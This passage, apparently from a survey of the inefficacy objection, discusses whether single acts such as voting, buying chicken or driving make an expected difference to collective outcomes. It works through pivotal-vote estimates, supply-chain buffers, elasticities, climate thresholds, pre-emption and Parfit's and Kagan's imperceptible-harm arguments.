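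California's 55 electoral votes were more likely to be needed than New Hampshire's, at 18% compared with less than 1%. But if a state's votes were needed, a tie was much less likely in California, at 1 in 100 million compared with 1 in 70,000 in New Hampshire.

The estimates depend much less on the assumed distribution of vote margins for close states than for safe ones. Gelman and colleagues used a distribution that allows for more surprises than a normal distribution does, and estimated that a voter in the District of Columbia had a 1 in 500 billion chance of being pivotal. A normal distribution would have given 5 × 10^−85. For Ohio, their estimate was 1 in 32 million, and a normal distribution would have given 1 in 29 million.

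Ord applies the lower bound to two-stage elections by using it twice. If n₁ people vote in a constituency, there are n₂ constituencies with equal power, and the underdogs' chances are p₁ locally and p₂ nationally, then

chance of being pivotal ≥ (2p₁/n₁) × (2p₂/n₂)

Suppose a country has 650 constituencies of 50,000 voters each, and the national underdog has a 20% chance of winning. In a marginal seat where the local underdog has a 40% chance, a voter's chance of being pivotal is at least 1 in 102 million, about a third of 1/n, where n is the number of voters in the country. In a safe seat where the local underdog has a 1% chance, the chance of being pivotal is at least about 1 in 4 billion.

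The safe-seat figure is too high, because p₂ must be the national underdog's chance given that the local result is a tie. Ord warned in a later comment that if California were ever tied, Republicans would probably have won overwhelmingly elsewhere, and its electoral votes wouldn't matter. The same is true of safe seats in the British and Australian lower houses. A two-stage system might give voters the same average chance as a single count, while giving most of them very little and those in marginal seats much more. Gelman, discussing Ord's bound in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, notes that the chance of a tie in California is far less than 1 in 20 million, although no more than 20 million people vote there. This is consistent with Ord's formula, which gives a bound near 1/n only when the underdog has a serious chance.

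Geruso and Spears (2020) show in *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College* that, in principle, close results could be more frequent under either the Electoral College or a national popular vote.

### Estimates for 2024

Silver (2024), in *The state of play in the 7 states that will decide the election*, wrote that anyone who knew the winners in the seven swing states could name the winner of the 2024 presidential election about 99% of the time. According to Good Morning America's *The 2024 election could come down to a single tipping-point state*, the outcome had depended on one state in only seven of 39 presidential elections since 1868.

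In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024), Neyman used Silver's forecasting model to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide the election. In the model, adding one percentage point to Kamala Harris's margin in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the presidency by about two percentage points, which is about 1 in 3.4 million per vote. Neyman estimated the chance at 1 in 6 million for a typical swing-state vote and about 1 in 28 million for an average American vote.

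Neyman was partly correcting people who had inferred a much higher chance from the closeness of past elections. A swing-state vote is less likely to be pivotal than the roughly 1 in 100,000 chance that the 2020 result might suggest. Joe Biden's victory that year depended on 42,918 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, but Neyman put the chance that fewer than 100,000 votes would decide the 2024 election at only about 25%, and nobody could know beforehand which states those votes would be in. In August 2016, a leading forecast rated votes in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire as especially powerful, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

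A commenter on Neyman's post had made a separate estimate for Pennsylvania a week before the election, and got 1 in 874,000. Most of the difference from Neyman's earlier estimate comes from the spread of the forecasts. The margin in Pennsylvania had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points in Silver's forecast at the end of August and about 1.7 in the commenter's. Both forecasts were centered on a nearly even race, so the commenter's narrower spread made a tie about three times as likely. Neyman replied that redoing the calculation a week before the election had also given about 1 in a million, because the race had stayed close and there was less time for it to change. Donald Trump's winning margin of more than 120,000 votes in Pennsylvania doesn't show that either estimate was wrong.

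### Forecasts with two peaks

Ord's and Barnett's bounds can fail if a forecast has a peak on each side of 50%. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, accept that earlier philosophers dismissed the case for voting too quickly, but argue that such forecasts are realistic. In each of their four cases, Daisy is polling at 52%, but a result of 48% is more likely than a tie:

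- Pollsters struggle to reach one group of voters. Either they have corrected for this and Daisy gets about 52%, or they haven't and she gets about 48%.
- A terrorist attack just before the election might move 4% of voters from Daisy to Donald.
- A guru controls 4% of the vote and may switch sides.
- Donald's supporters belong to a minority that rarely votes, but polls showing a close race bring them out.

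They cite evidence for each mechanism, including that some polls in 2016 reached too few white voters without college degrees. They don't estimate how often two-peaked forecasts occur.

Barnett answers Liron and Enoch in correspondence that effects like these may be small and rare, and may cancel out. Even when they are large, the possible error will sometimes be about the size of the favourite's lead. The second peak then falls at about 50%, which makes a tie more likely. Barnett adds that voters will rarely know that such a peak exists. Liron and Enoch reply that voters sometimes do know, especially about a local race. They also doubt that uncertainty about the shape of a forecast can simply be added to the ordinary uncertainty about who will win.

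Ord's earlier essay considers forecasts with several peaks. The bound still holds if all the peaks are on the same side of 50%. If a voter expects a landslide but doesn't know for whom, the forecast may be a mixture of two single-peaked forecasts, and the bound applies to each. If the underdog has a 5% chance in both, a voter's chance of being pivotal is at least 1/(10n).

The dip between two peaks also has to be very deep to matter. Suppose Daisy will get about 52% or about 48% of a million votes, and the result is normally distributed around each figure with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A tie is less likely than a result at either peak, but its chance is still about 1 in 185,000, more than five times 1/n. With a standard deviation of half a point, the chance falls to 1 in 37 million. It drops below 1/n only if the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 points. With two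 peaks, the chances condition therefore fails only when the voter is unsure which possibility is true but could predict the result very precisely under either.

Liron and Enoch's most direct example is Silver's forecast for the 2014 Senate elections, in which Republicans were most likely to end up with 52 seats but more likely to have 49 or 50 than 51. That forecast was about seats, whereas Barnett's assumption is about votes in a single race. It is relevant to Ord's two-stage bound, though, which also assumes a single peak in the number of constituencies won. The commenter on Neyman's post recalled a similar pattern in *The Economist*'s forecast for 2024, where the two most likely results in the seven swing states were Trump winning all of them and Harris winning all of them. Gelman and colleagues' method doesn't require a single peak at the second stage, because it counts the simulated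 elections in which a state's electoral votes would decide the result.

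## What if slack or other people would absorb the contribution?

Voters can learn from polls roughly how far they are from a tie, and if they know their seat is safe, the expected difference of a vote is tiny. Budolfson argues that shoppers are often in the same position. The supply chain between a customer and a farm contains buffers, meaning slack that absorbs small changes before they reach the outcome. Supermarkets throw some meat away, and wholesalers sell out-of-date stock to dog food makers. If one customer leaves a chicken on the shelf, perhaps a little more meat goes into dog food and no farmer raises fewer birds.

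Other people can absorb a contribution too. In cases of pre-emption, someone else would have brought about the same result if this contributor had not acted. For example, if one driver leaves the car at home, another driver may burn the petrol instead.

### From the average effect to the expected difference

Budolfson's target is the claim that one person's expected difference equals the average effect. The argument for it, on this reconstruction, runs as follows:

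1. Some number of people within a large range, n, will act in a certain way, and n such acts together would have the effect E.
2. You don't know how many people will act.
3. Therefore, the expected effect of your own act is E/n.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people may know a lot about the number without knowing it exactly, as with the forecast of 300 signatures for a petition that needed 600.

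The obvious way to repair the argument is to replace the second premise with the stronger claim that you have no other evidence about what your act would do. Budolfson accepts that the average effect might then be a reasonable estimate, but he thinks the new premise is generally false, since anyone can find out something about how supply chains work. If he is right, no argument from numbers alone can show that the expected effect of your act equals the average effect.

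### Richard's T-shirts

In Budolfson's main example, Richard prints paper T-shirts and sells them online. They cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although monthly sales have stayed between 14,000 and 16,000 for many years. A neighbour buys the leftovers and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month.

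There is a threshold here, and crossing it adds 5,000 shirts. By analogy with Kagan's butcher, a customer might expect a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, which comes to one shirt per purchase. But a purchase is pivotal only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt that month. Suppose the forecast of other sales is a normal distribution around 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. This puts about 5% of months outside the range from 14,000 to 16,000, which is generous, since Richard's sales have never left it. The threshold is six standard deviations away, so

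P(exactly 18,000) ≈ 1/(500√(2π)) × exp(−6²/2) ≈ 1.2 × 10^−11

Multiplying by 5,000 gives an expected difference of about 6 × 10^−8 shirts, or one extra shirt for every 16 million purchases.

A little doubt about the forecast makes this figure much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the forecast is useless, in which case any sales number from 10,000 to 30,000 is equally likely. The chance of exactly 18,000 sales is then about 1 in 2 million, and the expected difference is about 0.0025 shirts. This is about 40,000 times the earlier figure, but still only one extra shirt for every 400 purchases. Even a customer who was certain that the forecast was useless should expect to add only a quarter of a shirt, because the range of possible sales is four times the size of the extra print run.

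The example therefore shows that expected and average effects are not always equal. The expected difference could still be large enough to matter, since printing a shirt might do far more harm than buying one does good.

Budolfson thinks real markets resemble Richard's business. Ranchers who own their land look mainly at their finances, their pasture and the price of feed, and they tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford. If conditions get worse, many will feed the herd less before they shrink it. Even if one purchase of beef somehow moved the price of cattle by a cent, the number of cattle would hardly change.

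In another example, Budolfson says that if Norcross's argument worked for chickens, it would also show that someone who switches off the lights at home can expect to reduce the amount of power generated. This conclusion is quite plausible, though Budolfson means it to be absurd because the change is far too small for the power company to measure. A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match use almost from moment to moment. If one house uses less power, most of that reduction will show up as less generation, even though nobody at the power station can tell which house was responsible.

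If buffers did make purchases harmless, producers could exploit this. Budolfson imagines factory farmers who deliberately raise and waste more animals so that no single purchase can affect the total. A utilitarian would then have no objection to buying their chickens, even though the farmers caused more suffering to bring this about. This implication is awkward for utilitarians even if no farmer would do this.

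### What a shopper would have to know

Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds, usually further apart, but don't remove them, and Kagan had already allowed for thresholds that are very far apart. The expected difference falls below the average only if the effect of crossing a threshold doesn't grow in proportion to the gap between thresholds, or if the buyer knows that the next threshold is a long way off.

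Richard's customer does know this, because the story gives the past sales, the print run and the exact number at which the print run changes. Shoppers have no comparable information about chicken. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could say roughly where the thresholds are, since the relevant ones concern production over many years.

A shopper can infer very little about the effect of a purchase from the fact that a system is wasteful. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, describe an egg producer who restocks a warehouse only when it is nearly empty. That buffer is a threshold of one warehouse-load. Other waste stays the same whatever customers do. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, compare a shop that orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month with one that always orders a thousand more than that. The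 second shop wastes far more meat, but when expected sales rise by one chicken, both shops order one more.

More information would usually lower a shopper's estimate, as Hedden acknowledges, because most purchases aren't pivotal. But occasionally it would raise the estimate a great deal. Suppose that shoppers at a thousand shops each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000 extra chickens to suffer. If they all learned whether their purchase was pivotal, about 999 would find that it was harmless, and one would find that it would cause 1,000 chickens to suffer. The average would still be one chicken per shopper. To lower that average, buffers would have to keep nearly all shoppers away from thresholds nearly all the time.

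Hedden also thinks the point about ranchers covers only the short run. Ranchers may raise the same number of cattle this year whatever happens to the price. But lower profits leave them with less to invest next year, and a few may switch to sheep or give up. A single purchase is very unlikely to have such an effect, but the standard reply is only that it has a small chance of a large effect.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, and they disagree about how much people actually know. Hedden concedes that no argument can settle the matter before anyone looks at the evidence. An evil demon could use misleading evidence to convince everyone that they were nowhere near a threshold, and the expected difference of each purchase would then be tiny. Budolfson needs shoppers in real markets to have good evidence that they are nowhere near a threshold.

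Michaelson's *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* takes a position between them. It contrasts two imaginary producers. Chicken Demon is a world monopoly whose owner enjoys killing chickens and raises as many as possible regardless of sales, so boycotting it would spare no birds. Chicken Angel raises exactly one chicken for each order. Michaelson thinks the real market is closer to Chicken Demon than it first appears, but that even a very small chance of making a difference might justify giving up meat.

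It is easy to exaggerate how much a forecast changes the expected difference. In one of Michaelson's examples, a butcher orders another 25 chickens once 23 have sold, and the number that other customers buy each day follows the total of two twelve-sided dice. A purchase is pivotal when the dice add up to 22, which happens on three of the 144 possible rolls, or 1 in 48. The expected harm of a purchase is therefore 25/48, or about half a chicken. Michaelson concludes that it is far below one chicken because middling totals are the most common.

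It also helps to compare how many people it would take to use up a buffer with how many are willing to act if they have reason to. If Richard expects to sell 15,000 shirts, it would take 3,001 extra customers to increase the print run. If only 500 people would buy a shirt for that purpose, they can't succeed even together, so a theory that implies each of them shouldn't bother is good advice for all of them. If 5,000 people are willing, they could succeed together, but then each should be less confident that sales will stay near 15,000, because the others may be reasoning the same way.

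This comparison answers the charge that people who correctly follow consequentialism will together bring about results they deplore. But it implies that a few vegetarians in a well-buffered market may as well eat chicken, which many people would reject. Each of the 5,000 might also have good evidence that the others will stay at home, in which case the original puzzle arises again.

### From a million chickens to one

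Isaacs and colleagues start with large changes in demand, whose effects economists can estimate, and work down to a single purchase. Suppose Americans bought an extra million chickens in a week, about half a percent more than usual. On the estimate they use, farms would raise about 760,000 more chickens. If we add the purchases one at a time, their expected effects must sum to 760,000, so the average effect is 0.76 of a chicken per purchase.

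A single purchase could then have almost no expected effect only if others among the million had much larger effects. But a million extra purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells products from more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if the first extra purchase at a supermarket had almost no effect and the third had a large one, or if the effect of a purchase in one town depended heavily on what people bought in thousands of shops elsewhere.

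Isaacs and colleagues also have an argument that allows production to rise in jumps of any size. However jagged the relationship between sales and production, shoppers don't know where on it they are, and their uncertainty smooths out the jumps. Let E₁ be the expected number of extra chickens that farms raise because of one more purchase, and E_N the expected number for N more purchases. Then

E₁ ≥ E_N/N − bt

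Here b is an upper bound on the average effect of N extra purchases, whatever the starting level of sales. The term t measures how concentrated the forecast is. For a forecast with a single peak, t is the probability that sales fall within an interval of length N around that peak.

Suppose a shopper forecasts that Americans will buy 9.6 billion chickens this year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Most people couldn't forecast this precisely, since it means being 95% sure of the total to within about 0.2%. If N is one million, t is about 0.04. If b is 2, one purchase makes an expected difference of at least 0.76 − 0.08, or 0.68 of a chicken.

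The same formula gives no such guarantee for Richard's shirts. Production responds only to changes of several thousand sales, so let N be 5,000. On average, 5,000 extra purchases would raise production by about one shirt each, so b is 1. But almost the whole forecast lies within 2,500 of its centre, so t is also about 1, and the lower bound is zero. Unlike the chicken forecast, this one is narrow compared with the gap that sales would have to cross to change production.

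The Kantian Chicken Factory, an example by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, is a harder test because it looks more like a real business. This sandwich chain orders a million chickens a month and sells just under 20 million sandwiches. It cuts its order by 5,000 chickens only if sales fall below 19.9 million, which hasn't happened for ten years. Still, Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, leads to more than 0.08 of an extra chicken in expectation. This figure falls below 0.001 only if the customer is more than 99% sure that the month's sandwiches will use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens.

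Budolfson also stresses that a supply chain has many links, each of which might lose the signal from a purchase. Isaacs and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly example. Shops send changes in their orders to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, and one pigeon in ten arrives. Wholesalers pass the changes on to farms by skywriting, which also works one time in ten. Only 1% of purchases would have any effect, whether there were a million purchases or one. Since production does respond strongly to large changes in demand, losses of this kind can't be that severe. But the example covers only random losses, and the other two arguments are needed to deal with a buffer that absorbs every small change and lets large ones through.

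Those arguments assume that only the total number of purchases matters, but an employee might know that one particular shop has over-ordered. They also assume, as Hedden's version does, that the level of sales isn't correlated with where the thresholds lie. Both assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary shopper buying chicken, but neither would hold for somebody who worked for Richard.

Some people find it obvious that the staff behind a meat counter would do nothing differently if one customer hadn't come in. Isaacs and colleagues agree that this is almost certainly true of any given purchase. But the expected difference depends on whether the chance that they would act differently is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and intuition is a poor guide to that.

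### How much less do farms produce?

McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, describe how a purchase might affect a farm. Supermarket tills record each sale and automatically order replacements. Distributors use those orders to decide how often to send new flocks to their contract chicken growers. When demand falls, most growers carry on as before, but those closest to giving up lose a contract or wait longer for the next flock. Many of them are in debt and on short contracts. Competition ensures that some growers are always close to giving up.

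On McMullen and Halteman's figures, a large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day. If a distributor's smallest possible adjustment is to delay one flock by a day, the threshold is about 900 birds. They therefore give each purchase about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. The number of birds comes from industry data, but the chance depends instead on shoppers not knowing how close the next threshold is, which is the point in dispute.

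They add that a purchase can affect later orders, whereas a vote doesn't carry over to the next election. A chicken that a customer leaves in the shop today may reduce tomorrow's order, or the one after that. Budolfson rules this out in the T-shirt case by stipulating that the shirts disintegrate after a month. Chickens spoil even faster, but the shop can still use its sales records when it places later orders.

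Other customers also absorb part of any change. When someone stops buying chicken, the price falls very slightly, and other people buy a little more. Economists describe such responses with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production falls. If these are d and s, then in the simplest model of a market each chicken that someone stops buying reduces production by

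s/(s + d)

of a chicken. If farms produced the same amount at any price, s would be zero and other people would eat every chicken that a vegetarian gave up. If farms could expand or contract easily at the same cost per bird, s would be very large and the fraction would be close to 1.

For chicken, the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk put the fraction at 0.76, and Isaacs and colleagues use their estimate. Rose (2019), in a question on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, mentions an older range of 0.06 to 0.7. One reply cites a review of 23 estimates, which put the elasticity of American demand for poultry at 0.68. This figure is d in the formula, so it is not an alternative to 0.76. Together, the two figures imply that s is about 2.2. With the same d, the fraction would be 0.23 if s were 0.2 and 0.94 if s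 were 10.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how readily farms adjust, which is easier over several years than over a few months. Because growers can leave the industry and use their land and labour for something else, McMullen and Halteman expect a fraction close to 1 in the long run. They acknowledge that long-run supply is hard to measure and that accurate studies of particular industries are lacking.

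Other complications could raise or lower the estimate. A 2025 comment on Rose's question argues that 0.76 is too low for someone who gives up several animal products at once. When only chicken gets cheaper, other people switch to it from beef and pork, but they have less reason to switch when all meat gets cheaper. Another comment points out that lower demand for chicken may reduce the price of animal feed, which would make other meat cheaper to produce.

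Goodwin (2024), in *A 'Differential' Differential Demand System*, finds from American data for 1980 to 2019 that meat buyers respond more strongly to large price changes than to small ones, which they may ignore altogether. The usual estimates might therefore overstate how many people would buy more chicken because of the small price drop that one vegetarian causes. That drop could still lead someone to buy more, so the argument about small chances also applies to these buyers' decisions.

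For chicken, this evidence supports an expected difference somewhat below the average but of the same order of magnitude. Nobody could observe the effect of a single purchase, so this estimate infers the effect of small changes from a measured response to large ones. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, however, judges that attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests that replies to the objection may do better at showing that being vegan is good than that it is obligatory.

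### A threshold crossed a moment later

One person's emissions might change only when a climate threshold is crossed. Suppose that rising levels of greenhouse gases cause more floods and storms at certain thresholds, and that one car trip takes the atmosphere over one of them. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* discusses a paper in which Budolfson argues that the trip still makes no difference, because without it other people's emissions would have crossed the threshold an imperceptible moment later. If the trip emits 10 kg of carbon dioxide and the world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, skipping the trip would delay the crossing by about eight millionths of a second.

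The philosopher John Broome replies that even such a short delay can matter because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow until they change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that a disturbance is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. A drive might send a hurricane towards a city or away from it, and these possibilities cancel out in the expected difference.

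The philosophers Morgan-Knapp and Goodman accept that the possible harms and benefits cancel out for a walk in the park, which also disturbs the air. They think a drive is different because carbon dioxide warms the planet and so makes worse weather slightly more likely. Nefsky rejects this, arguing that the drive changes only the timing, by a minuscule fraction of a second, and that such a change is no more likely to do harm than good.

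But a delay has value if things are getting worse. Suppose that crossing a threshold adds an average of $1 trillion a year to storm damage. Crossing it eight millionths of a second later avoids about 25 cents of expected damage. Norcross's steady stream of new vegetarians works the same way, since each extra convert makes the next cut in production come slightly sooner. A drive still slightly worsens the odds of storm damage, even though chaos makes it impossible to say which storm it will affect.

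Nefsky thinks a better reply to Budolfson starts from the possibility that governments will eventually bring emissions down. Greenhouse gas in the atmosphere would then peak some time after emissions began to fall. If the peak would otherwise be just below a threshold, one more drive could take it over, and nobody else would have done so a moment later. A single drive therefore has some chance of making a lasting difference. But Nefsky considers this coincidence highly unlikely, and thinks the expected harm may be too small to outweigh even the pleasure of a Sunday drive.

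That depends on the size of the harm as well as the chance. Suppose there is a threshold at every billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, crossing each one does $100 billion of harm, and the peak is equally likely to fall anywhere between two thresholds. A trip that emits 10 kg then has a 1 in 100 billion chance of taking the peak over a threshold, so its expected harm is $1. As with Norcross's chickens, the spacing of the thresholds doesn't matter if the harm grows in proportion to the spacing. To put the expected harm much lower, a forecaster would have to predict the peak to well within a billion tonnes, which is about nine days of the world's emissions, and nobody can do that.

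### When someone else would do it anyway

Broome's estimate of the expected harm from a drive in an SUV is also one dollar. Venkatesh quotes this estimate and considers it too high. Such estimates assume that if one person emits a tonne less, so does the world. Pre-emption can make this assumption false in two ways.

Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government limits total emissions and firms buy permits to emit a share of them. If a customer uses less electricity, the power company needs fewer permits, and other firms can buy the ones it doesn't use. As long as the cap stays the same and firms use all the permits, the customer's saving doesn't reduce total emissions. Similarly, if people will eventually burn all the fossil fuel they can get at, one person's restraint only leaves more for others to burn.

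Venkatesh doesn't claim that either mechanism cancels the whole saving. Many emissions need no permit, some fuel will probably stay in the ground, and slower emissions may do less harm. The expected difference shrinks by the share that other people replace. If they emit an extra 600 kg for every tonne that one person saves, an SUV drive does 40 cents of expected harm instead of $1. Similarly, other customers eat about a quarter of the chicken that a vegetarian gives up. A few environmentalists avoid this problem by buying permits and leaving them unused, so nobody else can emit under them.

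In other cases, replacement is certain. Venkatesh borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If George refuses, another chemist will do equivalent work. The job matters a great deal, but refusing it makes no expected difference. The same reasoning applies to beneficial work, such as an AI safety research job that an equally able candidate would otherwise fill.

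The standard reply doesn't answer this objection. A shopper who doesn't know where the thresholds are still has a chance of crossing one, but George knows that somebody else will take the job. If there were a 5% chance that nobody else would take it, refusing would have a 5% chance of stopping the work. But the replacement might also do more dangerous research than George would, and Venkatesh notes that these possibilities could cancel out.

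In the clothing industry, a factory owner who pays workers better may lose orders to a rival who pays less, and a brand that pays its suppliers more may lose customers to a cheaper one. Venkatesh, following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, argues that each firm can then say the same harm would continue without it, even though the firms together cause it.

Whether cases like George's are a puzzle depends on the people waiting to take over. If they are determined to do the work, neither George nor any group of chemists who share his scruples can stop it. If they would refuse for the same reasons as George, replacement isn't certain. The case is hard when two chemists both hate the work, but each correctly expects the other to take the job if it stays open. Neither can stop the research by refusing alone, but they could stop it by agreeing that both will refuse. Venkatesh suspects the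 solution to such cases will have to be political and collective. Where emissions are capped, for example, people can campaign for a lower cap, and other emitters can't undo that reduction by buying spare permits.

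## Does every collective outcome have a threshold?

There may be no threshold in an imperceptible-difference case, unlike in cases where a buffer keeps the threshold from being reached or other people cross it first. If a contribution would change nothing that matters, however many other people contributed, it has no chance of being pivotal, so its expected difference is zero.

If the value of every outcome is an exact number, the telescoping sum seems to rule such cases out, since steps that are each worth nothing can't add up to something. Someone who thinks pain is too vague to have an exact value can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it applies.

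### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they leave the victim in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

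As Parfit shows with a parallel case about thirst, two plausible claims about pain can't both be true here. The first is that a pain can't get worse unless the sufferer could notice the difference. The second is that if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. If nobody can notice one turn of the switch, the first claim implies that the pain after no turns is at least as bad as the pain after one, which is at least as bad as the pain after two, and so on. By the second claim, the pain after no turns is then at least as bad as the pain after a thousand, which is absurd.

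Parfit rejects the claim that a pain cannot get worse without the sufferer noticing. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, so they could also mind a pain slightly more without realizing it. Each torturer then adds about a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims, and so causes as much suffering as in the bad old days.

Some people don't think tiny pains add up to a wrong in this way. Suppose only one torturer comes to work one morning, and natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as 500 turns would. If he presses the button, the effect is the same as that of the 501st turn on an ordinary day. Parfit is inclined to think this torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree. He therefore prefers to condemn the thousand torturers for what they do together. A theory that looks only at the difference each act makes can't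 use that explanation.

### Kagan's proof by contradiction

Kagan argues that imperceptible-difference cases are impossible. His torture machine has one victim, who feels no pain when all thousand switches are off and excruciating pain when they are all on. The proof runs as follows:

1. With no switches on, the victim answers "no" to the question "are you in pain?"
2. Assume that no state feels any different from the one before it.
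3. With one switch on, the victim must then still answer "no", because a new answer would show that the state felt different.
4. The same reasoning applies to the second switch, the third, and every other switch up to the thousandth. With all of them on, the victim must still answer "no".
5. But with all of them on, the victim is in agony and answers "yes". The assumption is therefore false, and at least one switch changes how the victim feels.

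Using more switches, each with less current, only makes the series longer. The change can come at a later switch than the first, and it can be smaller than a jump from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". The victim might start to hesitate, or might report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10.

People may miss such a change because they compare only neighbouring states. The 66th and 67th states might seem identical when the victim compares them directly, although the 66th feels the same as no current and the 67th doesn't. Kagan applies the same proof to the darkened sky. People call it blue when there is no smoke and grey when there is a lot, so some factory's smoke must change how it looks to somebody.

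Kagan concludes that all collective cases are threshold cases, some with a few large thresholds and others with many small ones. If a torturer thinks every number of other flipped switches is equally likely, flipping his own makes the same expected difference in both kinds of case. The size of the threshold cancels out in the same way in Norcross's chicken example.

### Does the proof assume an answer to the sorites paradox?

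One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap. This is the sorites paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it seems to arise from words with blurred boundaries, such as "bald", "tall" and "old". Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

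Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan's proof treats this puzzle as if it were already solved. To explain Nefsky's reply, Barnett distinguishes two versions of the proof in *No Free Lunch* (2018). In one, which omits the victim's answers, the claim is that if no single switch makes the pain worse, a thousand switches can't either. By the same reasoning, plucking a single hair must at some point make a man bald, which many philosophers deny.

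The other version relies on the victim's answers, which certainly change at some point. Kagan stressed that these answers are immediate, spontaneous reports of how each state feels. But Nefsky asks why a change in what the victim reports must reflect a change in what the victim feels. Hedden suggests that damage to the victim's body might affect the answers directly, and he doubts that people can make their reports depend on their feelings alone.

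Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, had already tried to make this kind of evidence more reliable. They were answering a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about someone who takes money to turn up the current in their own body, one unnoticeable step at a time, and ends up in agony. As Hedden describes their argument, the sufferer has unlimited time to try every setting repeatedly, and describes the pain each time in any words they like. The descriptions the sufferer tends to give clearly differ between the lowest and highest settings, so they must differ at least slightly between some two adjacent settings.

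This deals with unsteady answers but not with the effects of bodily damage. It also shows at most that two neighbouring states feel different, not that one hurts more, which is what matters. Hedden thinks two states could feel different and be equally painful, just as two paintings can look different and be equally beautiful.

Kagan says in a footnote that his proof doesn't solve the sorites paradox and isn't meant to. A grain can make a perceptible difference to a pile without turning it into a heap. This suggests a better defence, that a torturer who flips a switch does harm by making the pain worse, whether or not that switch makes the word "painful" apply.

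### Vague words and exact quantities

Nefsky also argues that a small change in something that causes harm need not change the harm. For example, she suggests that one more drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without changing the damage the sea does. She also suggests that there may be no exact number of fish at which the stock in the village lake loses its healthy ability to replenish itself.

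The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that only the word "healthy" is vague here. The fish will have some definite number of offspring whether or not anyone calls the stock healthy. Once the stock is low enough that people doubt whether it is still healthy, each extra fish taken, or every few, leaves it slightly less able to recover. The villagers need fish, so they lose something even if nobody can say when the stock stopped being healthy.

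Nefsky is still right that catching a particular fish or taking a particular drive might do no harm. But her argument undermines the standard reply only if no catch or drive does harm, however many came before it.

Fairness is a harder case for the view that only words are vague. Suppose two poor communities have equal claims to a large supply of water. Nefsky thinks that a fair division is an approximately even one, and that a few drops either way don't make it any less fair. In the comments, the blog post's author answers a similar example by suggesting that perfect equality may be fairest, and that each drop of difference may make the division very slightly less fair. This reply is less convincing than the one about fish because it changes what most people mean by a fair share.

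Another of Nefsky's examples is a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Once the voltage is close to a kilovolt, a slight disturbance in the room could change the reading at any moment, so Nefsky denies that the last nanovolt added before the change made the difference. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* agrees that it may not have been the last one. But given the conditions when the reading changed, there was a lowest voltage at which it would change, and one of the nanovolts brought the voltage up to that level.

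As with an unreliable count of votes, each nanovolt near the kilovolt slightly raises the chance of a changed reading.

*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* turns these replies into a list. Along with rounding to zero and the first-increment fallacy, it includes three more:

- The *chunky fallacy* is to say that a system doesn't respond to small changes, although it responds to large ones and enough small changes make a large one.
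- The *verbal vagueness fallacy* is to infer that a harm is vague because the word for it is.
- The *fluctuation fallacy* is to infer that there is no definite threshold because its position depends on luck.

The chunky fallacy is easy to confuse with a legitimate point about buffers. Richard's T-shirt business doesn't respond to one more customer when sales are near 15,000, but it would be a mistake to say that there is no level of sales at which it would.

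### A difference that nobody can detect

Hedden repairs Kagan's proof by relying on the meaning of "exactly as painful as" instead of the victim's answers. If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second is exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. If every state were exactly as painful as its neighbour, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Since it isn't, at least one pair of neighbours must differ in how painful they are.

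The victim may be unable to tell which pair it is. Someone can be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still be able to tell A from C, because undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one. Hedden compares the victim to a thermometer, which can give the same reading for two objects that aren't equally hot.

Hedden's argument doesn't require a solution to the sorites paradox. It is hard to deny that a "not painful" state remains so after one more tiny increase in current, and he leaves that puzzle open. It is much easier to deny that neighbouring states are exactly as painful as each other, because the pain may differ very slightly. The argument also works for fairness, since if each state is exactly as fair as the next, the first must be exactly as fair as the last.

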